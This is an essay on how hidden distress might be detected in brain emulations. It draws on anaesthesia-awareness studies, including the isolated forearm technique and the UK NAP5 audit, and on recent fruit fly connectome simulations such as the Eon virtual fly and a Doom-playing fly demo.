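# Detecting hidden distress in brain emulations: lessons from anaesthesia awareness and nonverbal pain assessment

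## Consciousness, responsiveness and memory can come apart

A surgical patient who has received a muscle-paralysing drug but too little anaesthetic can hear the surgeon talking and cannot move, speak or open her eyes. She looks unconscious to everyone in the room. General anaesthesia is usually a mixture of drugs that alters consciousness, limits the body's stress response to surgery and keeps the patient still (Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues, *General Anesthesia*, 2019). The stillness often comes from neuromuscular block, a drug-induced muscle paralysis that leaves the brain awake unless an anaesthetic is also at work. Neuromuscular blocking drugs entered anaesthetic practice in the 1940s. *Consciousness and responsiveness* (Boly, Sanders and colleagues, 2013) points out that they removed movement as a major sign of insufficient anaesthesia.

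Accidental awareness is consciousness during intended general anaesthesia. *Consciousness and Anesthesia* (Teig, Hudetz and Mashour, 2012) traces the first report to Bigelow's 1846 account of ether. The cases that patients remember afterwards are rare, but they show that staff can mistake paralysis for unconsciousness. *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* extends this point to people with severe brain injuries.

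A similar question arises for brain emulations. If an emulation showed no reaction to anything, what would count as evidence that it was in distress? A brain emulation is software that reproduces the causal workings of a particular nervous system at some chosen level of detail. Observers see what it does through a readout, a rule that turns the model's neural activity into a movement or a score. Today's fruit fly simulations fall short of full emulations. They are connectome models, which start from a wiring map of neurons and synapses and guess or fit most other properties.

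Hidden distress here means unpleasant experience that produces no output an observer would ordinarily read as distress. Clinicians have looked for it in patients for decades. Nobody has shown that any of their tools detects experience in an emulation, so applying clinical methods to emulations relies on inference.

### Five things that usually go together

An awake person who burns her hand has an experience, knows what is happening around her, can react, remembers it later and dislikes it. These five things usually occur together, but each can occur without the next, so one does not prove the rest.

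People can have experiences without being connected to their surroundings, as when they dream during sleep or under anaesthesia. Researchers call this disconnected consciousness. Connected consciousness includes experience of the outside world, such as a voice or an incision. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that leaves the brain unusually active, can produce disconnected consciousness. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026) cites a study in which every participant coming round from the drug reported long dreams unrelated to the room they were in.

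A patient can be connected but unable to respond, as when a paralysed patient hears the surgeon. Patients can also respond and later recall nothing. When anaesthetists keep the paralysing drug out of one arm (the isolated forearm technique), some patients squeeze a hand on command during anaesthesia, but few of them remember it. The experiences people do recall are not always unpleasant. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) reviewed 157 studies with 87,866 participants and found that the dreams were mostly pleasant and drew on ordinary autobiographical material.

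Bonhomme and colleagues sort the possible states of an anaesthetised patient like this:

| State | Perceives surroundings | Inner experience | Purposeful response to command | Explicit memory | Implicit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconsciousness | No | No | No | No | Possible |
| Disconnected consciousness | No | Yes | No | Possible | Possible |
| Connected consciousness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible, probably rare | Possible |

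The "yes" under response holds only if the patient has a working limb, since full paralysis prevents the response without removing the experience. In the last column, explicit recall means that a person can report an event from memory, while implicit memory is a trace that affects later behaviour without such a report. On this scheme, implicit memory may form even when the patient is unconscious. So if a stimulus left a lasting change in an emulation's simulated synapses, that change alone would not show that the emulation had experienced the stimulus.

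An experience can be unpleasant without awareness of one's surroundings or later recall. A nightmare is unpleasant even though the dreamer is disconnected from the outside world. A patient may also suffer during an operation and forget it completely, so an interview the next day would not reveal the suffering.

### Nociception, pain and distress

Nociception is the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, and it can occur without felt pain. An unconscious patient may pull an arm away from a noxious stimulus by reflex. Bonhomme and colleagues cite imaging work in which noxious stimuli still activated the spinal cord and cortex under propofol, a common intravenous anaesthetic, although the drug had reorganised the cortical networks that handle nociception.

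Pain is an unpleasant experience of the kind that injury normally causes. Distress is broader and includes fear, breathlessness and the helplessness of being unable to signal. A paralysed patient whose painkillers work perfectly may feel nothing from the incision and still be terrified.

This suggests two possible mistakes in assessing an emulation, though extending the evidence to emulations is an inference. One is to treat activity in a simulated nociceptive pathway as proof of pain, when it would show only that the model processes harmful input. The other is to treat an inactive pathway as proof that there is no distress, when distress could have another source.

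### Why a lack of response is weak evidence

Sanders, Tononi and colleagues (2012), in *Unresponsiveness ≠ Unconsciousness*, gave these distinctions their usual form in anaesthesia research. They define consciousness as subjective experience, which dream reports show is common during both sleep and anaesthesia. Dreamers do not experience their surroundings, so consciousness must be distinct from connectedness, the experience of one's environment. Studies with the isolated forearm technique show that connectedness is also distinct from ordinary responsiveness. By their count, a median of 37% of patients who looked anaesthetised answered a command. They conclude that anaesthesia has to prevent the experience of surgery, which it can do by either abolishing consciousness or disconnecting it from the environment.

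Boly and colleagues report that patients in the forearm studies who answer commands rarely move the free hand unprompted. Watching for spontaneous movement is therefore a much weaker test than giving commands, because the same person can look unconscious until someone asks for a response.

Sanders and colleagues also suggest that light anaesthesia disables the structures beneath the cortex that support spontaneous behaviour, while the cortex and thalamus keep integrating information and so producing consciousness. Intact noradrenaline signalling, they suggest, keeps the patient connected. This mechanism is more speculative than the conceptual argument, which doesn't depend on it. It assumes that integrating information produces consciousness, which is a contested theory.

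The forearm step itself relies on inferring experience from an appropriate hand squeeze. Chauhan and Khan cautiously write that the studies show connected responsiveness and "potentially" connected experience. Most people would still accept the inference, because a patient who squeezes twice on request is a human being who was plainly conscious an hour earlier. Emulations have no such history of accepted cases of consciousness. The argument shows that an emulation's silence would not prove that it lacks experience, but the argument alone gives no reason to think that it has any.

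In *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?*, Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022) treat both behaviour and self-report as unreliable signs of consciousness. They add that people sometimes report experiences from states that researchers had classified as unconscious, such as deep sleep.

### How to judge a test for a state nobody can observe

Nobody can look directly at another person's experience, so anyone who evaluates a test for it must compare the results with something else. That something is the reference standard, the best available evidence of the true state. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears:

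sensitivity = true cases flagged ÷ all true cases

specificity = non-cases cleared ÷ all non-cases

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 anaesthetised patients, 50 are aware. A monitor sounds an alarm for 40 of them and for 95 of the 950 unaware patients, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct, because unaware patients far outnumber aware ones. The monitor also misses ten aware patients.

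Now suppose the researchers can identify aware patients only by asking them the next day. Two of the 50 remember, and both happened to set off the alarm, so measured sensitivity is two out of two, or 100%. The 48 who forgot count as non-cases, so measured specificity is 865 of 998, about 87%. The monitor has not changed, but the ten aware patients it missed are now counted as correct negatives.

A response to command is a better reference standard than memory, but it also depends on abilities other than consciousness. To squeeze a hand on request, a person must hear the words, understand them, hold them in mind, decide to comply and move. A brain signal that separates people who squeeze from people who do not may reflect any of these steps. Boly and colleagues warn that researchers can confuse a marker of consciousness with the behaviour they used to validate it. If the signal reflects preparation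 for movement, it may be missing in a conscious person who cannot prepare to move. The original study would not reveal this error, because it would have counted such a person as unconscious.

A measure may be unreliable when used outside the group in which researchers developed it. Fast electrical activity at the scalp, in the gamma band, was long a candidate marker of consciousness, but Boly and colleagues note that muscle activity often contaminates the recording. Part of the signal that seems to indicate wakefulness may therefore come from working muscles, which a paralysed patient lacks.

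Ketamine can cause the opposite error. Depth-of-anaesthesia monitors use electrical signals from the forehead to calculate a number meant to track the level of anaesthesia. Their makers developed them largely with drugs that slow the brain's rhythms. Chauhan and Khan explain that adding ketamine can move the number up towards "awake" while anaesthesia deepens.

An unresponsive emulation would neither answer commands nor give a later report. An investigator could still compute a score from its simulated activity, but nobody could determine the score's sensitivity.

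### What unresponsive volunteers reported

The clearest evidence that unresponsive people may be having experiences comes from asking them soon afterwards. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, Kantonen, Laaksonen and colleagues (2023) gave 160 healthy men aged 18 to 30 an hour of propofol, dexmedetomidine (a sedative), sevoflurane (an inhaled anaesthetic), S-ketamine or a saline placebo. They chose doses they expected to leave half the volunteers unresponsive. Every two and a half minutes, a recorded voice asked each man to press two handles secured to his wrists. At the end, the team stopped the drug, tried to rouse those who had stopped responding, and interviewed everyone they could.

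| Drug | Unresponsive | Interviewed about that period | Reported dream-like experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 15 | 11 | 4 (36%) |
| Dexmedetomidine | 20 | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Sevoflurane | 30 | 11 | 5 (45%) |

That makes 24 of 40 interviewed men. None of them reported anything indicating connected experience. The seven unresponsive men on S-ketamine were still too affected by the drug for an immediate interview.

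The dream reports are the stronger half of this result, although their timing is open to dispute. *Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness* raises the objection that in earlier work with gradually rising doses, the experiences might have occurred when drug levels were low or while people were waking up. Kantonen and colleagues held the dose roughly steady for 40 minutes, which makes the first possibility less likely. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, another volunteer study, researchers woke unresponsive people abruptly and questioned them at once, and most described internal experiences. This method leaves less time to dream while waking up, though no interview method can rule that out completely.

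The absence of connected reports is much weaker evidence. Even if the men had remembered everything, zero cases in 40 interviews would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Their memory was in fact very poor. The men who kept responding must have heard the recorded voice in order to press the handles, but only one of them reported awareness of external events. The scan analysis classed 49 men on active drugs as responsive, so the interview's sensitivity for connected experience was perhaps 2%, a rough figure because the interview analysis sorted the men slightly differently. The study also classed unresponsive men as disconnected unless they explicitly reported something external, and 25 of the 65 unresponsive men in the table gave no interview about the period. Kantonen and colleagues acknowledge the amnesia, but note that earlier experiments with repeated awakenings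 and immediate interviews seldom found awareness of the outside world in unresponsive people. This is reasonable support, though it comes from other experiments.

The percentages also don't apply to surgery. Sikka and colleagues found dream recall of 40% to 80% in many experiments and typically 3% to 8% in large clinical trials. Recall is higher when people are interviewed earlier, so forgetting probably explains some of the gap. Depth of anaesthesia may also explain some of it. *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* likens the experimental state to moderate sedation rather than surgical anaesthesia.

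The brain scans from the same 160 men help test whether an observer could detect experience from neural activity, without an interview. Responsive and unresponsive men had similar drug levels, so differences between them should reflect their state more than the dose. Under propofol, dexmedetomidine and sevoflurane, the unresponsive men used less glucose in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with much of the cortex. S-ketamine did not show this pattern. However, the scans compared connected men with disconnected men, and the disconnected group included dreamers as well as men who reported no experience. Many of the dream reports followed states of low brain metabolism. An observer who took low activity to mean no experience would have been wrong about those men, and the scans did not show whether their dreams were pleasant.

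## How an emulation can lose its outputs: the fruit fly models

When a volunteer stops pressing a handle, an anaesthetist can check whether the hand still works. A simulated nervous system has no hand unless somebody builds one. It consists of numbers that change over time, and a readout converts some of them into behaviour. Since 2024, researchers and hobbyists have built several readouts for models of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Their work shows in detail how an output can go missing, although it gives no reason to think that any of these models suffers.

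### A brain whose behaviour is one firing rate

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from a wiring map of the adult fly's brain. Every neuron follows the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule. Excitatory input raises its voltage, inhibitory input lowers it, and the voltage leaks back towards a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and resets. Two equations describe this:

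dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input that has recently reached it. The voltage leaks away over about T = 20 milliseconds, and the input fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds. The resting level is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45. When a neuron fires, g in each neuron it contacts jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

number of synapses × (+1 if excitatory, −1 if inhibitory) × 0.275 millivolts

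With these values, a resting neuron fires only if roughly 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once.

Shiu and colleagues took the synapse counts from the map and almost everything else from earlier fly research. They fitted only the 0.275, a single constant for the whole brain. Mineault (2026) calls this fitting trial and error in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. They chose the value that made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons were driven at 100 spikes per second. In a living fly, MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. The model has no proboscis, so Shiu and colleagues use MN9's firing rate as a proxy for the movement. They assume that more firing makes extension more likely, but the exact relationship is unknown.

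The model did well within these limits. With the real synapse strengths, sugar input activated MN9 in every run. When the team shuffled the strengths at random, sugar input activated MN9 in 1 run out of 100. Of the 164 predictions the team could check against living flies, 91% were correct. The figure falls to 84% without one large screen in which most neuron types had no effect on MN9.

This readout can miss the model's response to bitter taste. Bitter food makes a fly hold its proboscis back, and in the model, adding bitter input to sugar input reduces MN9's firing. But every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, and inhibition has no effect on a silent neuron. Bitter input alone should therefore leave MN9's firing at zero, the same as with no input. Other neurons in the model do respond to bitter input, and they hardly overlap with those that respond to sugar. The inhibition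 of MN9 also depends on a modelling choice, because it disappeared when the team treated the neurotransmitter glutamate as excitatory.

The example shows only that an aversive input can change a simulated network while the output that observers watch stays the same. Detecting bitterness is not the same as being in distress, and the model lacks hunger, other internal states and the slower chemical signalling known as neuromodulation. It also treats dopamine neurons as ordinary excitatory cells.

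### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. According to Futurism, the company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross claimed that the fly was the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce multiple behaviours. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further and announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Eon joined the Shiu model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

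1. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar or dust, activate matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates the resulting activity.
3. A program reads a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and turns their activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The body moves, which changes what it senses.

Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each neuron's activity should affect the movement. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies then produced the leg movements. A living fly does much of that work in its ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of the company's claim, points out that Eon simulated none of the cord's roughly 15,000 neurons. It argues that a simple script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the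 same video. The critique allows that the brain model might still have meaningful internal dynamics, but the video cannot show whether it does.

That objection is convincing, and it applies equally to movements the fly did not make. Flies normally flee from looming objects. In the brain model without a body, Eon Systems found that activating neurons that detect looming also activated neurons that trigger escape. But the team had not yet built escape into the virtual body. They also describe the fly's simulated vision as somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on behaviour. A viewer who saw the fly keep walking could not have told whether its escape neurons were active.

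Outsiders have had trouble checking the details. Someone who spent about three days replicating part of the system complained in a blog post, *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, that Eon had not released its code. Andregg responded to the broader criticism by saying that uploading has different levels. But by that standard, according to the critique, the Shiu model was already a partial upload.

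### The male fly map and the Doom demonstration

*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a later, more complete map, which covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly and has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. The Janelia research campus in the United States, which led the project, first unveiled the map in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (HHMI Janelia, 2025), and the journal *Cell* published the paper on 3 September 2026. The map includes the nerve cord, so researchers can trace routes from the senses to the motor outputs.

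A wiring map gives the number of synapses between neurons, but Mineault notes that it omits the synapses' exact strength and delay, and each neuron's electrical properties. Anyone simulating the fly must supply these, and must also decide what to feed into the network and what to read out of it.

Three days after the *Cell* paper, software engineer Alex Wormuth announced that he was training the fly network to play the shooting game Doom. His program converts the brightness and colour of each frame into signals for simulated visual neurons (3,335 for brightness and 811 for colour), according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026). It then translates the network's activity into turning, moving forward and shooting. When the character is hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons of type PPL101. Wormuth called this "reinforcement" in his announcement, which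 Gizmodo (2026) reproduced, but press reports called it punishment.

PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* gives the fullest description of the signal, which alters the strength of nearly 4,200 connections to a neuron called MBON11, in the part of the fly brain that supports learned associations. Wormuth warned that he had no evidence that the model was learning to survive longer, and that an earlier version had failed tests of conditioning. Infobae reported that the character was still failing to survive after thousands of rounds.

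So "punishment" here means a pulse that changes synapse strengths, and like implicit memory, such a change does not prove experience. If the pulse did come with something unpleasant, the network could not express it in the game, where it can only move, turn and shoot. A public web page shows the network's activity and synapse strengths, but nobody knows which patterns would indicate distress.

Other developers connected the map to Super Mario 64, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Wormuth set up a fly model to trade bitcoin with $100. According to Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026), he programmed a profit to activate fifteen reward neurons and a loss to activate two neurons that handle unpleasant stimuli.

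Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, looked for the source code behind the demonstrations. Most of those he could examine did not complete the loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on one track and did not work on others, so it made little use of the fly's visual input. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself until it produced the desired output. Mineault argues that the fly's wiring is irrelevant in such cases. Getting a full loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

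### Are these models conscious?

Mineault says bluntly that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. Qubit concludes the same, because a connectome records connections rather than the activity of a living brain, and because the simulations reproduce only a fraction of what neurons do.

These omissions are good grounds for doubting that the models feel anything. The broken loop is a weaker reason, because a paralysed patient also has one and may be fully conscious. It does mean that success or failure in a game is weak evidence about the network. Whether a far more faithful emulation would be conscious is a separate question.

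Some people were uneasy anyway. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient and does not want the experiments to stop, but he objects to the lack of respect. The map came from a living animal, and he sees a small chance that future sentient software will descend from it. If people treat a fly's wiring as a toy, he asks, what will they do with a cat's, or a human baby's? His worry is about the habits people form, so it doesn't depend on the present models feeling anything. A column in the newspaper Al Bayan also accepts that there is no conscious fly in the machine. Its writer is troubled that people who had a digital copy of a small nervous system chose to send it into battle and punish it for losing.

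One developer felt sorry for the flies and built them a heaven, which Qubit describes as flowering meadows with endless fruit trees. Nobody could check whether it helped. The meadow looks pleasant to people, but its effect on the network depends on which simulated neurons the programmer stimulates, and nobody knows which patterns of activity, if any, would be better for a fly model.

### Six ways to lose an output

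The fly models suggest at least six ways an emulation's output could be missing or misleading. The clinical counterparts below are analogies for how a signal gets lost, and do not imply that a fly model has a patient's experiences.

| What goes wrong | Example from the fly models | Clinical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the motor neurons | The 2024 brain model has no nerve cord, so it lacks the motor neurons for the legs | Advanced motor neurone disease |
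| Motor output is left unconnected | Eon's program reads a handful of over 1,000 descending neurons | Neuromuscular block |
| A programmer chose or trained the readout | The Beat Saber demonstration was overtrained on one track | A helper guiding a patient's hand across a letter board |
| The virtual body cannot express the state | Eon's fly had no escape behaviour | A face too stiff to grimace |
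| Sensory input never arrives | In the 2024 taste experiments, the fly's other senses received no input | Spoken commands given to a deaf patient |
| The run is too short or too fast to watch | Each trial of the 2024 model covered one second | A brief awakening between two checks |

Most of these would hide a state, but a chosen readout can also make a state appear to exist when it doesn't. Suppose a programmer made the Doom program play a scream whenever the two PPL101 neurons fired. The fly would seem to suffer each time its character was shot, although the programmer had changed nothing in the network. A programmer could also train a readout to look contented. Behaviour that someone has fitted to a model is therefore poor evidence about the model's state, whether the behaviour looks distressed or calm.

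An investigator could ignore the body and watch neurons that respond to threats. This avoids some of the problems, but the investigator still has to choose which neurons to watch, and the fly's threat circuits are not fully known even after decades of research. The Transmitter's *New imaging combo uncovers expanded threat-processing network* (2026) reports that researchers combined two kinds of microscopy and found previously unidentified neurons that respond to threats. A readout based on the neurons already known would have missed them.

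Missing input causes a different error. If a simulated shadow never reaches the visual neurons, the lack of an escape response is not evidence that the model is in a neutral state.

The speed of a simulation affects whether observers notice what happens in it. One second of the 2024 model takes about five minutes to compute on a single processor thread. That is slow enough to inspect, but one simulated second is too short to show anything that develops over minutes. A future emulation might run too fast for a person to follow. At a thousand times normal speed, an hour of simulated time would pass in 3.6 seconds.

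An investigator can in principle record every simulated neuron in an emulation at every step, including those that don't connect to anything further, which isn't possible in a patient. The difficulty is interpreting the recording well enough to tell whether it shows distress.

### How far away larger brains are

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) classifies a model that only matches a system's outputs as a simulation, not an emulation. The report rated existing models of worms, fish, flies, mice and humans on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

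One bottleneck is recording neural activity. Reportedly, nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron detail. The best attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the neurons in a small worm. Without such recordings, modellers have to infer how neurons behave from wiring alone, which leaves many of the neurons' properties unknown.

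The gap is much larger for mammals. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. A human sample of similar size contained about 16,000 identified cells, but people had fully checked the tracing of only 104. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain expected a fully checked map of the zebrafish brain and a map of part of the mouse brain to come next. They said modelling the human brain's 86 billion neurons remained out of reach.

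The evidence that Zanichelli and colleagues collected suggests that going from a fly emulation to a mouse emulation takes more than scale, although Wissner-Gross told readers it was a matter "of scale, not of kind". A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's. Researchers also do not know which biological details an emulation needs, and they cannot yet reliably infer a neuron's function from its structure.

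The cost of mapping brains may fall quickly. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion for human checking alone. With better microscopy and automated tracing, it says, about five years and $100 million is now plausible. The essay predicts the first emulations of simple animals such as flies within years and of a human within decades. These are forecasts by an advocate of the field, and they depend on large investments that nobody has yet made.

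Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. They ran about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed, which took about ten hours. But they had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has.

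According to Asimov Press, researchers have modelled only regions of the mouse brain, such as 50,000 neurons from a column of visual cortex. A model like that contains no motor neurons, so it could not show any behaviour unless somebody added a readout.

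## Accidental awareness in the UK national audit

Patients who cannot move during surgery can usually talk a few hours later, so staff can ask them what they noticed. Most of what anaesthetists know about accidental awareness comes from such accounts. The largest collection is the Fifth National Audit Project (NAP5), which covered every public hospital in the UK and Ireland. The Royal College of Anaesthetists published its findings in *Accidental Awareness during General Anaesthesia in the United Kingdom and Ireland* (2014).

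### How the audit counted cases

The organisers waited for people to come forward rather than interviewing patients. In the UK, 269 local co-ordinators, all consultant anaesthetists, looked out for reports in their hospitals and sent in a return every month, even when they had heard nothing. A report counted if the patient, or someone speaking for her, stated that she had been aware when she expected to be unconscious. The first report to the health service had to fall between 1 June 2012 and 31 May 2013, but the operation could have taken place at any time, and one person came forward 62 years afterwards.

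A panel then reviewed 300 anonymised reports. At least four members examined each report, and a larger group, usually of 12 to 16, reviewed it again. The panel judged 141 to be certain, probable or possible cases of accidental awareness. Many of the rest concerned sedation, drug mix-ups or old events with no surviving notes.

To calculate rates from the reports, the organisers needed to know how many general anaesthetics UK hospitals give each year. Hospitals surveyed their work for a week in September 2013, which gave an estimate of about 2.8 million.

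| Group | Reports | Anaesthetics a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All certain, probable or possible cases | 141 | 2,766,600 | 1 in 19,600 |
| With neuromuscular block | 155 | 1,272,700 | 1 in 8,200 |
| Without neuromuscular block | 11 | 1,494,000 | 1 in 135,900 |
| Caesarean section | 12 | 8,000 | 1 in 670 |
| Children | 8 | 488,500 | 1 in 61,100 |

The two rows on neuromuscular block include drug errors and intensive-care cases, so they add up to more than 141.

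These rates count only reported cases. A quarter of the 141 patients came forward a year or more after the event, but the denominator covers a single year. The calculation therefore assumes that late reports of old operations roughly balance the reports that recent patients have yet to make. Even if all 471 requests to file a report had been genuine cases, the rate would have been only about 1 in 6,000.

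Patients who received a paralysing drug were over 16 times as likely to report awareness. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that size, even though there were only eleven cases without the drug. One likely reason is that patients without the drug can move. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) describes how anaesthetists treat jerks and grimaces as signs of light anaesthesia and give more anaesthetic or pain relief, which may end an episode before it becomes memorable. Paralysis may also make the experience bad enough that patients report it.

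### Interviewing every patient

Other researchers question every patient, usually with the Brice interview, a short set of open questions from 1970. *The relationship between different bispectral index and the occurrence of dreams*, a trial protocol, sets out a modified version. Staff ask the patient for the last thing she remembers before going to sleep, the first thing she remembers on waking, and whether she recalls anything in between. They also ask whether she dreamed and how the dream felt, but they don't ask directly whether she was awake. Under this protocol, a memory counts as awareness if staff who were present confirm the event or if the investigators are convinced that it is real.

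The Royal College of Anaesthetists cites two large studies of this kind. Sebel and colleagues (2004) interviewed just under 20,000 patients in the United States and found 25 cases, about 1.3 per 1,000. Sandin and colleagues (2000) reported a similar rate. Rates in obstetric surgery are higher, and one earlier study found 1 in 384. *Accidental Awareness Under General Anesthesia During Cesarean Section* reports 5 cases among 1,161 patients at five centres in Bosnia and Herzegovina, about 1 in 230. Most of these cases occurred at the end of the operation as the anaesthetic wore off.

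Small studies give only imprecise estimates of the rate of accidental awareness. *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams* gives an incidence of 0.3%, based on one case in about 300 patients. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50.

Researchers who rely on existing records find far fewer cases. *A 7-Year Retrospective Multisource Analysis on the Incidence of Anesthesia Awareness* identified two certain cases among 21,099 cancer patients, about 1 in 10,550. The studies that the Royal College collected show how widely the results vary:

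| How researchers found cases | Rate |
|---|---|
| Repeated structured interviews in one study | 1 in 100 |
| Brice interviews in most large studies | 1 to 2 in 1,000 |
| A general question, a day after surgery, about problems with the anaesthetic | 1 in 6,279 |
| Brice-type questions within 48 hours, in a hospital quality programme | about 1 in 14,500 |
| Spontaneous reports to NAP5 | 1 in 19,600 |

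Definitions also differ, but this does not explain the gap. The review *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness* excludes the periods when a patient is still going under or is meant to be waking up. Almost two-thirds of the NAP5 cases happened during those periods, so this stricter definition would make the audit's rate even lower.

### Why the way of asking matters so much

Memories of awareness can take days to surface. Sandin and colleagues found six cases in the recovery unit, seven more one to three days after surgery, and another five one to two weeks after surgery. A single interview on waking would have missed two-thirds of the cases. The Royal College of Anaesthetists suggests that memories of waking up, which make more sense to the patient, may at first interfere with memories from the operation.

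Late recall cannot be the whole explanation. Thirteen of those 18 patients had remembered by the third day, yet the quality programme that asked similar questions within 48 hours found less than a tenth of the usual rate. The rate found may also depend on who asks, how carefully they follow up a vague answer and how they record it.

Patients also don't always report awareness. In one study of 46 people who had been aware, 85% had told somebody but only half had told hospital staff. The Royal College suggests that patients may stay silent because the experience was too trivial to mention or too traumatic to talk about. There is some evidence for both. About a third of the cases that interviewers find involve pain or distress, compared with about half of those in NAP5, so people seem more willing to volunteer a bad experience. But several patients in the audit had avoided medical care for decades.

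The triviality of some experiences explains only part of the gap between the cases interviewers find and those patients volunteer. If interviews find awareness in about 1 in 600 patients and a third of those cases are unpleasant, then roughly 1 patient in 1,800 has an unpleasant experience. If half of the NAP5 reports are unpleasant, the corresponding rate is about 1 in 40,000. On this rough arithmetic, interviewers find over 20 times as many unpleasant cases as patients volunteer.

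Some of the interview cases may be mistakes. Nobody knows how often repeated questioning creates false memories, and the Royal College thinks its panel would have rejected some cases that interview studies accept. In one earlier study, patients who had never received a general anaesthetic reported awareness under it as often as those who had, which suggests that many people do not know what kind of anaesthetic they were given. But false reports could explain the whole gap only if about 97% of interview cases were wrong, which is hard to believe when investigators check the stories with staff. The true rate of remembered awareness is therefore probably much nearer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 20,000.

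The difference between interviews and spontaneous reports is greatest in children. Interviewers found awareness in about 1 child in 135, some 450 times the rate of spontaneous reports. In obstetric surgery the two methods differ only two- or threefold. Children may not know that anything went wrong, or may tell a parent who tells nobody else, and reports to NAP5 often arrived only when the child had grown up. Children are also suggestible. The Royal College describes an experiment in which children who had never been to hospital came to believe they had, after adults repeatedly encouraged them to answer questions about the visit. The difference could therefore arise because children don't report awareness, because interviews lead some to report awareness that never happened, or both.

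Interviews also miss patients who cannot be interviewed. *Detection method of intraoperative awareness*, a randomised comparison of 2,112 patients, included only those with normal cognition who could speak after surgery, and excluded anyone who went to intensive care. Even patients who can be interviewed cannot report awareness if they formed no memory of it. The University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2* contrasts recall in 1 or 2 patients per 1,000 with the 4.6% who responded to commands during anaesthesia in an earlier study.

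### What patients found distressing

Patients in the 141 NAP5 cases most often described being unable to move (42%) or communicate (41%). Only 18% mentioned pain, and two patients thought they had died. About half of all the patients were distressed at the time. Of these, 67% were distressed mainly because of paralysis, and 11% identified pain alone and did not report paralysis.

One patient felt no pain and, even when asked directly, reported no paralysis. The patient could hear conversations and feel somebody drawing a line along one leg, and described the experience as "being alive only in the head". The patient later had a psychotic episode and developed post-traumatic stress disorder. The distress came from being cut off from everyone else, so a pain score would not have detected it.

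The report also prints an account by a woman called Sandra, who woke during a dental operation when she was twelve. She tried to move her eyes, then her toes, then every other part of her body, until an arm came free and she hit the surgeon. Staff told her she had imagined it. For about fifteen years she had nightmares in which a monster leapt on her and paralysed her, and they stopped only when she connected them with the operation.

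Patients who were distressed at the time were more likely to suffer lasting harm. Of 70 distressed patients, 55 (79%) had moderate or severe lasting effects, compared with 2 of the 68 who were not distressed (3%). The odds of such effects were 121 times higher in the distressed group. That figure probably overstates the link, because the panel often judged distress and harm from the same second-hand report, sometimes within days of the event, but it is hard to doubt that distress was associated with more harm. Most episodes lasted less than five minutes, and the Royal College of Anaesthetists found no clear relation between how long an episode seemed to last and how distressing it was.

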